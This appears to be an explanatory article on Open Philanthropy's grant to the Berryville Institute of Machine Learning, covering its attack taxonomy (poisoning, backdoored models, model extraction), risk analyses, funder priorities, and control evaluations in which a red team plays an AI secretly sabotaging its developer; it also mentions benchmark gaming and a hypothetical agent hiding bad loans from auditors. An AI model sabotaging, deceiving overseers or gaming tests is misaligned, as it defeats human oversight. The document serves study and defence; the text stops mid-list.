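# Open Philanthropy's grant to the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, and BIML's other support

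## What are BIML and Open Philanthropy, and what is machine learning security?

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) is a small nonprofit research group in Virginia. It studies how to design machine learning systems (software that learns its behaviour from data) to resist attack and avoid failing badly. In January 2021, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, recommended a $150,000 grant for BIML's research. BIML came out of the commercial software security business, while Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find where money and effort do the most good.

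### From software security to machine learning

Gary McGraw, a software security researcher, founded BIML with three associates in January 2019, the month he left the software company Synopsys, according to The Parallax's *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)*. The interviewer did not name the associates. Lawfare's *Harold Figueroa* lists Figueroa as a co-founder. The other two are probably Victor Shepardson and Richie Bonett, since they share the bylines of BIML's first papers with McGraw and Figueroa. McGraw describes BIML as a 501(c)(3) in *Business*, a page on his own site. Under US tax law, a 501(c)(3) is a charitable, scientific or educational organisation that generally pays no federal income tax and whose donors can usually deduct their gifts.

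McGraw reports having worked on neural networks as a graduate student at Indiana University, and then spent more than twenty years at Cigital, a software security firm that Synopsys bought in 2016. BIML's method comes from those years. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) describes the 1990s as a time when hackers published exploits, the press publicized them, and companies fixed one bug after another without asking why their software had so many. Security people came to call this "penetrate and patch". In books such as *Building Secure Software*, McGraw promoted the alternative of "building security in", which means looking for weaknesses while the system is still a design and changing it takes less work.

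In 2019 McGraw told The Parallax that people were building machine learning systems much as they had built software in the early 1990s, without thinking about security. The analogy is weaker when it comes to fixing flaws, because a programmer can usually find the faulty line in ordinary software and rewrite it, whereas nobody wrote the millions of numbers inside a trained model. McGraw partly acknowledged this in the same interview, saying that the literature on attacks had not shown how to fix these systems, "or if they're even fixable".

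BIML works on machine learning security, the study of how systems that learn from data can be attacked or fail, and how to design them to resist this. The field differs from using machine learning for security work, such as spotting intruders on a network. It is also broader than adversarial robustness, which is how well a model works when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail.

### The attack taxonomy

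BIML's first product, in May 2019, was a classification of the known attacks on machine learning systems. *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (McGraw, Bonett and colleagues, 2019) divides them into manipulation attacks, which change what the system does, and extraction attacks, which get secret information out of it. Either kind can target the training data, the input to the finished system, or the model itself, making six categories in all.

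McGraw has used a bank's loan model to explain one of the cells, and the same example can explain the others too. Suppose the bank trains a model on its past loans, including each borrower's income, debts and repayment record, and then uses it to score new applicants.

| Target | Manipulation | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Someone slips invented loans into the bank's records, all repaid, all to staff of one company. The retrained model scores that company's staff too high. | An outsider questions the model repeatedly and works out confidential details of past borrowers. |
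| Input | An applicant makes small changes to an application, such as moving a debt between accounts, until the model approves it. | Someone who sees a customer's score, but not the application, works back to the customer's income or debts. |
| Model | The bank builds on a free model from the internet. Its publisher has trained it to approve any application that contains a certain odd phrase. | A rival submits thousands of made-up applications, records the scores and trains a copy. |

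The first two manipulation attacks look alike, but the applicant who doctors a form corrupts one decision, while the person who plants false loans corrupts later decisions about other people. If the bank's system is "online", meaning that it keeps learning while in use, a doctored application can do both, because the system also trains on it. One kind of attack can also make another easier. For example, a rival with a good copy of the model can test doctored applications on it without the bank noticing.

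McGraw and colleagues noted that input manipulation was by far the most studied of the six attacks, and they found few examples of model manipulation. They thought model manipulation deserved more attention because engineers often start from a model that someone else has published. The grid also distinguished data extraction from input extraction, both of which had been called "model inversion".

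BIML states that its taxonomy covers attacks on the learning system itself and leaves out attacks on the surrounding infrastructure, such as software frameworks and specialised chips. It therefore does not cover a thief who breaks into the bank's server and downloads the model file, although the bank would suffer much the same loss as from model extraction.

### Why a list of attacks is not a list of risks

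BIML uses "attack" to mean a coordinated exploit of several risks at once. The attack with invented loans works only if an unauthorized person can write to the loan database, nobody checks new records for oddities, and the attacker controls enough of the data to shift the result. Each of these conditions is a risk that other attacks could also exploit. A bank that blocks only this attack, say by deleting that company's records, is repeating penetrate and patch, because all three risks remain.

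Some security risks don't involve an attacker. If the bank's past lending was biased by race or sex, a model trained on it may repeat the bias, and the bank may break the law even though nobody tampered with the system. For this reason, McGraw (2022), in the lecture slides *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, rejects the common name "adversarial machine learning", which implies that someone is doing the harm on purpose. BIML treats such failures as security problems because it holds that an unreliable system cannot be secure, though one could object that this stretches "security" to cover any bad engineering.

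### The architectural risk analysis

An architectural risk analysis, sometimes called threat modelling, is a review that goes through a system's parts and their connections to list and rank what could go wrong by design. Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems* reported that most earlier work had dealt with protecting systems already in operation. BIML published its analysis in January 2020. Since every real system differs, McGraw and colleagues drew a generic one with nine parts, in rough order of construction:

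1. raw data in the world
2. dataset assembly (cleaning and converting the data)
3. datasets (the split into training, validation and test sets)
4. the learning algorithm
5. evaluation
6. inputs
7. the model
8. the inference algorithm, which runs the trained model on new inputs
9. outputs

BIML's researchers identified what could go wrong in each of the nine parts of a generic machine learning system, labeled every risk, and suggested controls for some of them. An engineer is meant to match the nine parts to a real system and go through the listed risks. As an example, the researchers matched the parts to Google's translation system, from the web pages it learned from to the sentences it produces.

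The nine parts have 13, 8, 7, 11, 7, 5, 5, 5 and 7 risks, for a total of 68. Ten more apply to the system as a whole, such as users trusting the output too much, which gives BIML's advertised total of 78. The printed list actually has 79 entries, because two risks in the inference section are both numbered 3. The error matters little, because the total depends on how BIML divided the system. Insecure storage appears under both raw data and datasets, and feedback loops appear under raw data, inputs and outputs, so dividing the system differently would have given a different number. The team ranked the risks by judgement, without assigning probabilities or costs.

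Data confidentiality is among the most important entries. A model trained on private records retains some aspects of those records, so securing the database afterwards does not fully protect them. The suggested control is to design the system so that extracting the data is difficult.

Another entry concerns confidence scores. If an applicant sees that the bank's model predicts a refusal with 51% confidence, they learn that a small change might tip the decision, and can keep adjusting the form while watching the number move. Hiding the score removes that help, but it also keeps the loan officer from seeing that the case was close. BIML does not settle which matters more and leaves the engineer to decide what feedback each user should get. Much of BIML's work consists of making such trade-offs explicit.

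A third risk comes from metadata, the information attached to data, such as a photograph's resolution. Suppose someone trains a program to tell dogs from cats, and the dog pictures happen to be sharp stock photographs while the cat pictures are low-quality internet memes. The program may learn to sort by picture quality and still score well on a test set with the same quirk. This flaw arises without any attack, but anyone who notices it can use it to fool the program.

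McGraw and colleagues also picked the top ten risks for the system as a whole. They put adversarial examples, the doctored inputs in the taxonomy, first, even though they complain that these get so much attention that they crowd out all other risks. Most of the other nine involve data, which fits their view that data matter more to security than the learning algorithm does.

### The representation hypothesis

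Besides the taxonomy and the risk analysis, BIML pursued a "working hypothesis on representation". A representation is the form in which a system encodes its data, both as input and inside the model. McGraw and colleagues wrote that controlling these representations is essential to understanding the attacks, and that better ones "can lead directly to more secure ML systems". They suspected that engineers were accidentally adding risk by concentrating on learning methods and neglecting representation.

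Engineers test a model on data they held back from training. This data resembles the training data, so a good result doesn't show how the model will handle different inputs, which an attacker can choose deliberately. Raw input also contains a lot of variation irrelevant to the task. A model can learn some of it mixed in with the useful signal, and then faint noise in an image may be enough to make the model mistake a turtle for a rifle.

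Other fields have met this problem, the authors argue, and they give the example of sharpening a blurred photograph. A blurred image *y* is the sharp image *x* after a blurring operation *A*, plus noise *n*:

*y* = *Ax* + *n*

Undoing the blur means dividing each component of the image by its singular value, a number that reflects how much of that component survived. Dividing by 0.01 multiplies the noise by a hundred, so engineers damp or discard components with very small singular values. BIML thinks machine learning systems should do something similar with input they cannot use safely. Under the heading "Wild speculation", it adds that animal senses already do this. Human hearing, for example, is limited to a band of frequencies.

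All this is suggestive, but it is not yet a scientific hypothesis, because BIML never states it as a single claim that an experiment could refute. BIML does not say how to measure "representational fluidity", the quality it thinks engineers neglect, and its 2020 analysis says the real trick is working out how much fluidity is too much. Two of its proposals are concrete enough to test separately. One is to screen data for atypical examples, and the other is to transform inputs to remove irrelevant variation. Even if both worked, that would show only that the two defences are useful, and would not make the general idea much more precise.

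### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Tuna and Moskovitz have been its main donors throughout, and by late 2025 it had helped them give away more than $4 billion.

Open Philanthropy is tied to effective altruism partly by its methods and partly by its people. In a 2016 essay for the organization, co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that many of its staff, including him, belonged to the effective altruism community and had many friends there. He acknowledged that this could make it hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it.

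The organisation chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, as defined by Coefficient Giving (2025). Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic funding it already receives, since a dollar should go further where there is less funding. Tractability is how much more progress philanthropic funding could bring about. AI has been a priority since 2016. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser, a senior research analyst at the organisation, told Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* that the staff judged AI risk very important and mostly neglected, but were far less certain that they could make a difference.

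A further principle, "hits-based giving", was decisive. Karnofsky's essay compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected value of the second is also 500 deaths prevented (0.1 × 5,000), so the funder counts the two as equally good. It will therefore back projects that will probably fail, as long as success would be large enough, and it expects a few big successes to make up for the rest. Karnofsky cited the research behind the Green Revolution in farming and the contraceptive pill as examples of such successes, but admitted that lists like this may suffer from survivorship bias.

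But nobody can calculate these odds for most real grants, and a funder who expects frequent failure can excuse almost any single failure. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current statement of the policy, is more guarded than the 2016 essay. It grants that the funder's estimates are probably too optimistic, which is a practical reason to lean towards safer projects, and it asks for clear goals and visible outputs.

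Open Philanthropy made the BIML grant through its focus area Potential Risks from Advanced AI. An early version of its page *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the area's purpose as supporting technical research that could reduce the risk of accidents, along with strategy and policy work to prepare society for major advances. Open Philanthropy was concerned about machines that might outperform people in nearly all intellectual work, and about harm on a global scale. By 2025 it counted more than 310 grants in the area, worth over $450 million.

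Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that outsiders tended to equate it with Good Ventures, although other donors gave more than $100 million through it in 2024 and over twice that in 2025. People also confused it with better-known organisations. In addition, "Open" had originally signalled unusual transparency, including published notes of nearly every conversation with an expert, which staff found they could not keep up as the organisation grew. Its programmes became funds that other donors can join, and the AI focus area is now the fund Navigating Transformative AI. Good Ventures remains a central partner, and the two jointly announced $3.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations on 30 November 2026 (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*,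 2026).

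## What did the grant pay for, and who else has supported BIML?

Open Philanthropy published only a short description of the grant. It wrote that it had recommended $150,000 for machine learning security research led by McGraw. The money was for a taxonomy of known attacks, work on BIML's idea that representation affects risk, and an architectural risk analysis. Open Philanthropy's team working on potential risks from advanced AI hoped that this would help advance the field, and gave no other reason for the grant. Catherine Olsson and Daniel Dewey were the grant investigators, the staff who looked into the case for the grant. They reviewed the description but did not write it, and BIML's staff also reviewed it.

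Open Philanthropy "recommended" the money because it advises donors, and other bodies then pay. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, the payer is most often the Good Ventures Foundation, but can also be a donor-advised fund (an account through which a donor gives to charities) or an Open Philanthropy affiliate. Good Ventures probably paid BIML, though the grant description does not name a payer.

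The grant was small for Open Philanthropy. In January 2021 its AI programme also gave almost $12 million, about eighty times as much, to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, according to Good Ventures' *Grants Database*.

Open Philanthropy's description leaves out how long the money was meant to last, how BIML would divide it, what BIML had to deliver, and whether anyone would evaluate the results. Open Philanthropy and BIML may have settled these terms privately. Other descriptions from the same month were only a little fuller. For example, Open Philanthropy's *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research* gives a term of three years for a $265,000 grant. Open Philanthropy later gave that research another $114,000 and noted that the money followed its January 2021 support. No similar follow-up grant to BIML has turned up in the public record. That is weak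 evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of the results, because BIML may never have asked for more money.

### A standing programme or new versions?

The stated purposes are odd because BIML had already published a taxonomy and a risk analysis, according to the dates in its list of results.

| Purpose of the grant | Before the award | After the award |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy of known attacks | Published in May 2019 | No new edition in BIML's list |
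| Hypothesis of representation | A working hypothesis, not yet tested | No result that BIML would defend as of March 2024 |
| Architectural risk analysis | Published in January 2020 | A new analysis, of large language models, in January 2024 |

The grant cannot have started either project, whatever the exact month of the award, because the first risk analysis came out about a year earlier. McGraw told The Parallax as early as June 2019 that his team was identifying and ranking risks. In the analysis, McGraw and colleagues wrote that they "mostly did this work for ourselves", to organise their own thinking. The finished work may well have helped BIML win the grant.

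When Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that the research "will focus on" building and performing these things, it was most likely using BIML's standard description of itself. In a lecture in July 2023, McGraw listed BIML's three research threads in almost the same words. He could have borrowed the wording from Open Philanthropy, since the lecture came after the award, but that is less likely because BIML had been working along these lines since 2019 and its staff had reviewed Open Philanthropy's text.

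If the three purposes simply describe everything BIML did, the grant supported its ongoing work of reading papers, meeting to discuss them, and writing something up when the group had enough to say. Alternatively, BIML may have promised new versions of its earlier work. This is plausible because BIML labelled its 2020 analysis "Version 1.0" and wrote that each design of machine learning system deserves its own risk analysis, so further analyses were an obvious next step.

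But a funder paying for a revision would normally have called it one. The next analysis also took three years to appear, and it dealt with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which the grant description does not mention. The standing programme is therefore the better guess, though BIML's application or the grant agreement could show that it is wrong.

On either reading, representation was the area with the most work left, and it has produced the least so far. In *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, March 2024), McGraw said that BIML had "crazy ideas" about representation but nothing it was "willing to stand behind yet". The ideas concerned properties such as sparseness, where only a few of a network's units are active at once, and distributedness, where the network spreads a concept over many units. McGraw thinks a science of representation is needed to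 explain how these networks work.

Part of the difficulty is cost. To find out how a choice of data affects what an LLM learns, a researcher would ideally compare two models that differ only in their training data. McGraw told Farrow that this would cost over a hundred million dollars. A $150,000 grant could still be useful, because researchers can run such comparisons on much smaller models, but the results might not carry over to LLMs. McGraw pointed out that nobody knew how small a model could get before it lost the abilities that make LLMs interesting.

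### Talks in a barn

BIML's first new output after the award was a series of recorded talks, *BIML in the Barn*, in 2021 and 2022. David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, gave one on how trained models leak information. In *BIML*, a note on the talk, he argues that differential privacy, the best-known mathematical guarantee against such leaks, does not capture all the risks.

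Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in a single record. A training method *M* satisfies the guarantee if, for every set *S* of possible results,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

When ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so an attacker who studies the finished model can hardly tell whether a given borrower was in a bank's loan data. But a model that satisfies this guarantee can still reveal what share of the bank's borrowers default, because removing one borrower barely changes that share. Evans called for experiments on leaks about whole datasets and the populations they come from, as well as about single records. This complicates BIML's 2020 advice on data confidentiality, because a bank could adopt the standard defence and still leak something it wanted to keep secret.

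### The 2024 analysis of large language models

BIML published *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* on 24 January 2024. The report adapts the earlier analysis to LLMs and identifies 81 risks, ten of them marked as most important. McGraw presented it that year in a keynote at NDSS, an academic security conference.

The main change was who controls the system. The 2020 analysis assumed that an engineer could redesign any of the system's nine parts. With a commercial LLM, four of the nine (dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation) are inside what BIML calls a black box, which only the vendor can open. BIML counted 23 risks in the black box, a little over a quarter of the total. A bank that builds a loan assistant on such a model can still check the applications going in and the decisions coming out, but it cannot see which documents the vendor trained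 on or how carefully the vendor cleaned them. As McGraw told Dark Reading, in *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape Risks*, companies such as Google and OpenAI are making those risk decisions for their customers.

In BIML's 2024 press release, *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models*, McGraw called regulation the only answer. BIML wanted the rules to apply to the makers of the underlying models before the businesses that use them. The report itself makes a suggestion to regulators on each of the 23 risks. McGraw compared such regulation to the ingredients list on a can of food, since a vendor would have to disclose what went into the model and how it was tuned afterwards.

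Disclosure would help a customer choose between vendors, but McGraw told Farrow that knowing where the data came from would not explain how the finished model works. He also said that the datasets are too big to check, which would be true for a regulator too.

BIML ranked adversarial examples as the biggest danger in 2020, but by 2024 it had replaced them with "recursive pollution", in which an LLM writes something false, somebody posts it online, and the next model learns it from there. The 78 risks in the 2020 analysis included a small version of this, with a rumour that Google Translate had once trained on its own translations. By 2024, McGraw thought anything collected from the internet after 2021 was suspect. Models have improved enormously since then, so pollution has not held back the field as a whole, but it could still introduce specific errors that are hard to trace. McGraw's claim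 in the same interview that LLMs do not reason also looks weaker now. The black-box argument does not depend on that claim, because a customer has the same trouble inspecting a hidden component whether or not the model reasons.

### "No Security Meter for AI"

In 2024 McGraw harshly criticized red teaming, which means hiring people to attack a model to find its weaknesses. He argued that nobody can test their way to security, and that a new system is not secure just because every known attack on it fails. BIML's latest paper, from May 2026, extends this objection to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to score and compare models.

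BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that a developer can't make an AI system secure by maximising its score on a security benchmark, partly because benchmarks are bad at measuring anything. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in training data, and a model may then do well from memory. BIML also cites UC Berkeley research showing that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents can be exploited for nearly perfect scores without completing a single task.

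Security is even harder to measure because it depends on how all the parts of a system work together. BIML adds that a model that is good at security tasks is not necessarily secure itself. It might be excellent at finding bugs in other people's software and still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document.

BIML then compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on penetration testing (hiring people to break in) and on one common type of bug, the buffer overflow. Over the following decades, software companies began to examine their code and designs as well. They eventually settled on measuring process, with standards such as the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which McGraw helped create at Cigital. An assessor using BSIMM records which security activities a company carries out, rather than scoring the security of its products.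 BIML expects something similar to work for AI. In the meantime, it wants developers to manage risk through good assurance processes and to clean up their "WHAT piles". The term seems to mean training data, since McGraw likes to say that ordinary programs specify how to do a task, while machine learning specifies what the result should be.

This is a persuasive warning against trusting a score. But the Berkeley result shows that eight benchmarks were badly built, and someone might be able to build better ones. Tests are also more useful than McGraw's remarks suggest, because they can reveal flaws even though they can't prove a model secure. If a bank tries a thousand doctored applications on its model and one succeeds, it has found a definite flaw, though if all of them fail, the next one may still fool the model. A process standard also has a weakness, because a company can carry out every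 recommended activity and still ship an insecure product. BIML accepts that its approach would not produce a "security meter" either.

A week later, in *On AI Security*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the paper a "good report" and quoted its summary, but added no further assessment. He has long known McGraw, who once sat on the technical advisory board of Counterpane, the company Schneier founded. BIML sends its subscribers McGraw's monthly interview podcast, *Silver Bullet*, as its 2026 newsletters show.

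BIML credits no funder in its list of results or its 2024 press release, so the only connection between the grant and this work is that the work came later. If BIML spread the $150,000 over the three years up to the LLM analysis, it had $50,000 a year, which might have paid for part of one researcher's time. By 2026 the grant was more than five years old, so it seems unlikely to have been an important cause of the benchmark paper.

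### Other money

No other institutional funder of BIML has turned up in the public record. In *Philanthropy*, a page about his charitable giving, McGraw writes that he staffs and runs BIML as its CEO and that "sizeable donations" are always welcome, but he does not name anyone who has made one. The page lists dollar amounts for his support of local clinics, a food bank and other charities but not for BIML, so it is unclear whether he gives BIML money or only his time.

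No tax return for BIML was found, nor any other statement of its income, spending or salaries. US charities generally have to file an annual return, which the public can see. For an organisation of BIML's size, a full return would show income and spending, but the public copy usually leaves out donors' names.

BIML seems to run largely on cheap or donated labour, judging by what is known about its staff. The 2024 press release lists four founders, McGraw, Figueroa, Richie Bonett and Katie McMahon, but not Victor Shepardson, whose name is on the early papers. McGraw described himself in 2024 as officially retired, after the sale of a company that had grown to about 500 people. Bonett had a job at Verisign, an internet infrastructure company, and McMahon, a former vice president at the music recognition company Shazam, was advising startups. Figueroa, however, had left a government contractor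 and was working for BIML full time by March 2024. A full-time researcher with that background would normally cost well over $50,000 a year, so BIML either had income besides the Open Philanthropy grant or had people willing to work for much less than they could earn elsewhere.

### How independent is BIML?

McGraw calls BIML "completely independent" in a 2026 social media post reproduced by Pulse Augur, a news aggregator. This is fair in the sense that BIML does not belong to a university or a company, gives its reports away under Creative Commons licences, and criticises the largest AI developers by name.

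But McGraw himself has interests in the industry that BIML writes about. His business page lists advisory posts at four companies, including Starseer, which is building technology to observe what happens inside neural networks, and Vaultree, which works on keeping data encrypted while it is in use. His active investments include Protopia AI, which sells software that protects the data AI systems use. He also advised CalypsoAI, an AI security company, until F5 bought it in September 2025.

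McGraw publishes these ties himself, and none is a gift to BIML. But they matter because BIML tells companies and regulators that data is the most important part of machine learning security and that somebody needs to open the black box. If its readers agree, firms that protect data or look inside models should gain customers, and McGraw could profit as an investor. He does not say whether his advisory posts are paid.

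McGraw's tie to Starseer is somewhat less worrying because it seems to have begun after BIML called for regulators to open the black box. His biography in the March 2024 interview lists CalypsoAI among his advisory boards but not Starseer, which appears only in later lists such as the one published by CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. His interest in how networks represent things also goes back much further, as he published his first paper on neural networks in 1989. The CalypsoAI tie is more worrying because he held that post within weeks of publishing a report in which he told security executives to worry more about LLMs.

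## Why would a funder worried about advanced AI pay for security work on present systems?

Open Philanthropy gave almost no reasons for the BIML grant, but it had explained a similar award in more detail. In 2018 it recommended a $100,000 gift to Stanford University for machine learning security research by Professor Dan Boneh and his then PhD student Florian Tramèr. Daniel Dewey, one of the two investigators of the BIML grant, also investigated the Stanford gift. Open Philanthropy's description of that gift is therefore the best available guide to how the team thought security research related to advanced AI.

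### The argument behind the Stanford gift

The argument begins with worst cases. A developer normally judges a model by its average error on test data, while a security researcher looks for the inputs on which it does worst. Let *f* be a bank's loan model, *x* an application, *y* the right decision and *L* the cost of a mistake. Then:

average loss = E[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

worst-case loss = E[max over δ in Δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*)]

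E is the average over all applications, δ is a change an attacker makes to one of them, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker could make. Suppose the model decides 99 out of 100 ordinary applications correctly, so its average loss is small. If most refused applicants could get approved by making some trivial change to the form, its worst-case loss is still large, and a test on ordinary applications would not reveal this.

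Open Philanthropy thought that probing worst cases was a promising way to ensure that models are "doing the right thing" in a way that generalises. The idea seems to be that a model that has learned what makes a borrower reliable should withstand cosmetic changes, while one that has learned a shortcut will not. The shortcut could also fail when the economy changes, even without an attacker. An attack can therefore reveal, before much depends on a model, that it has learned something its makers didn't intend.

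From there Open Philanthropy moved to the expectation that excellent security work would be very important for AI safety. It did not argue for this step, which is the most doubtful one. A doctored form shows that a model can make a mistake, but the bigger fear about advanced AI is that a competent system will pursue goals nobody gave it. Such a system might be very hard to fool, so resistance to attack may be necessary for safety but is not enough.

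Open Philanthropy also made the gift because it considered Tramèr a very strong student and expected more funding to move fields like this one in a good direction. It called the gift "a small nudge". In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser told Inside Philanthropy that the general approach was to fund great people in the field, since things would then probably go better than they would have otherwise.

The nudge applies most easily to BIML, since Open Philanthropy's one stated hope for that grant was to advance the field. The bet on a promising student doesn't apply, because McGraw had already had a long career. His reputation in software security might have drawn others from that industry into machine learning security, but Open Philanthropy never gave this as a reason.

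Worst-case probing applies only partly to BIML's design reviews, which did not attack any models or measure any losses. The reviews can help work out which changes belong in Δ. A robustness researcher usually fixes this set in advance, for example by allowing a tiny change to each pixel of an image, and a model hardened against those changes may still fail against others. A design review identifies the changes an attacker could really make by looking at who can write to the loan database, who sees the confidence scores and who trained the model that the bank started from.

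Open Philanthropy had some interest in this problem. It reimbursed Daniel Kang, Jacob Steinhardt and two colleagues $2,351 for technology costs in a study of robustness to "unforeseen adversaries", which it believed would speed up progress on worst-case robustness. But a design review only lists possible failures, and someone must still test whether they happen. A review of a translation system also provides little evidence about the goals of a future AI.

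### BIML among the robustness grants

Around 2021 Open Philanthropy funded a group of university researchers, each for three years, to work on adversarial robustness. The grant descriptions were very short. Typical examples are Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University Adversarial Robustness Research Dimitris Tsipras* and Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*.

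| Researcher and university | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry, MIT | $1,430,000 | Adversarial robustness | Good Ventures |
| Ludwig Schmidt, Washington | $730,000 | Early-career work on robustness | Good Ventures |
| Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford | $330,792 | Early-career work on robustness | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner, UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
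| Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Adversarial robustness | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia, Southern California | $320,000 | Early-career work on robustness and on inputs unlike the training data | Good Ventures |
| Cihang Xie, UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Early-career work on robustness | Open Philanthropy |

These seven grants total about $3.7 million, and BIML's $150,000 equals about 4% of that. Olsson and Dewey, who investigated BIML's grant, also investigated Wagner's. All seven grant descriptions present the research as "a means to improve AI safety", but BIML's has no such phrase and mentions only the field of machine learning security. This could be an accident of wording, but it fits the idea that BIML was a small side bet on the field, while the university grants were more directly connected to safety.

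Open Philanthropy spent far more on organisations that worked on advanced AI directly. Its 2021 grants included $9.42 million for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and $1.5 million for Stanford research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Redwood's grant was about 63 times the size of BIML's, and Stanford's was ten times. An essay contest on *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, also received more than BIML, at $195,470.

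These ratios somewhat exaggerate the difference in enthusiasm. Redwood's money was general support for a whole laboratory, while BIML was a handful of people in Virginia reading papers and could hardly have spent $9 million. Still, Open Philanthropy could have funded a larger security engineering group, or helped start one, and no such grant from that time has turned up.

### Securing models, testing hackers and guarding weights

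After 2021 the funder's security grants went to several quite different problems. One is securing models, which BIML works on. This includes, for example, making sure that a doctored application cannot fool a bank's loan model. Another is measuring hacking ability, such as whether an AI agent could break into the bank's computers. A third is protecting a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, from theft, since anyone who has them can run the model without its maker's restrictions.

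Tramèr's later grants were close to BIML's subject. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $25,000 for Tramèr and the PhD student Javier Rando to run a Trojan detection competition at a 2024 conference, according to Longterm Wiki's *ETH Zurich Foundation (USA) — Machine Learning Research Support*. Tramèr was by then an assistant professor at ETH Zürich. A Trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only on certain inputs, as in the bank's free loan model.

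Much more money went to measuring hacking ability. New York University was awarded $2.1 million in July 2024 for a test of how well LLM agents carry out cyber operations (Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*). Stanford received $2.9 million the same month for a test led by Percy Liang (Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*). Straumli, a company, received $400,000 (Open Philanthropy's *Straumli LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*), and the University of Maryland received $1.7 million (Open Philanthropy's *University of Maryland LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*). Kang, who had shared in the $2,351 reimbursement, now led an $800,000 project at Illinois (Open Philanthropy's *University of Illinois Foundation LLM Hacking Benchmarks*). The largest grant, $3.4 million in June 2025, was for a test at Berkeley covering every stage of a cyberattack (Good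 Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*).

These six grants come to about $11.3 million, three times the total for the seven robustness grants. By then LLM agents could use tools and run code, which gave a funder worried about catastrophes a reason to find out how much damage they could do. There was little reason to ask this about the systems BIML studied in 2020, because a loan model or a translation program can make harmful errors but can't break into computer systems.

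Open Philanthropy also paid to train security specialists. It says it recommended $139,228 for a pilot programme at Effective Altruism Israel to develop information security talent. Another $223,134 went to the AI company Conjecture for a four-week course on securing advanced AI systems, according to Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — Cybersecurity Bootcamp*. The course was for twenty people, so it cost about $11,000 per person.

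### What the funder wanted by 2025

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, with adversarial machine learning listed first. It argued that by exploring the worst-case behaviour of today's systems, researchers could measure and improve their ability to make an AI follow a specification. This is essentially the 2018 argument applied to LLM agents.

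But the funder had become more selective about which failures it wanted to study. In the accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy said that in its work on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules) it was more interested in safety than in security. By safety it meant violations that arise without anyone trying to cause them, and by security it meant whether an adversary can cause violations. BIML uses "security" for both, so Open Philanthropy would have counted some of what BIML calls security as safety.

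In the guide, Open Philanthropy also asked for "competent" violations. A loan agent that hides bad loans from the auditors to meet a target is pursuing a forbidden goal with some skill, whereas one that approves a bad loan because it misread an income has made a blunder. Open Philanthropy expected blunders to become rarer as models improved, so it preferred to study competent violations. Much of BIML's 2020 list concerns blunders, such as mislabelled data and unrepresentative test sets.

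One of the favoured areas, control evaluations, is nevertheless close to security engineering. A red team plays an AI that is secretly trying to sabotage its developer, while a blue team designs a system that gets useful work out of the AI without letting the sabotage succeed. Like a bank guarding against theft by its own staff, the blue team doesn't need to know whether the model is honest, as long as the checks and permissions hold. Open Philanthropy especially wanted cases that standard security measures could not solve on their own.

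### Coefficient Giving's current security priorities

The sums are now much larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. It does not give a separate figure for security. Redwood alone is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

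A grant as small as BIML's would fit this programme less well. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered security standards for AI developers and cybersecurity for model weights. Coefficient Giving typically offered new grantees between $200,000 and $2 million a year and preferred to leave smaller projects to other funders. It closed the call partly so that its staff could look for gaps themselves. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by a member of its AI staff, lists information security as one of the areas where they would look.

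The most detailed account of those gaps is a staff member's personal view. Chaver, in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, recommends five problems after what she calls a relatively shallow investigation:

- keeping models secret and untampered with
- controlling who may use them, to prevent misuse
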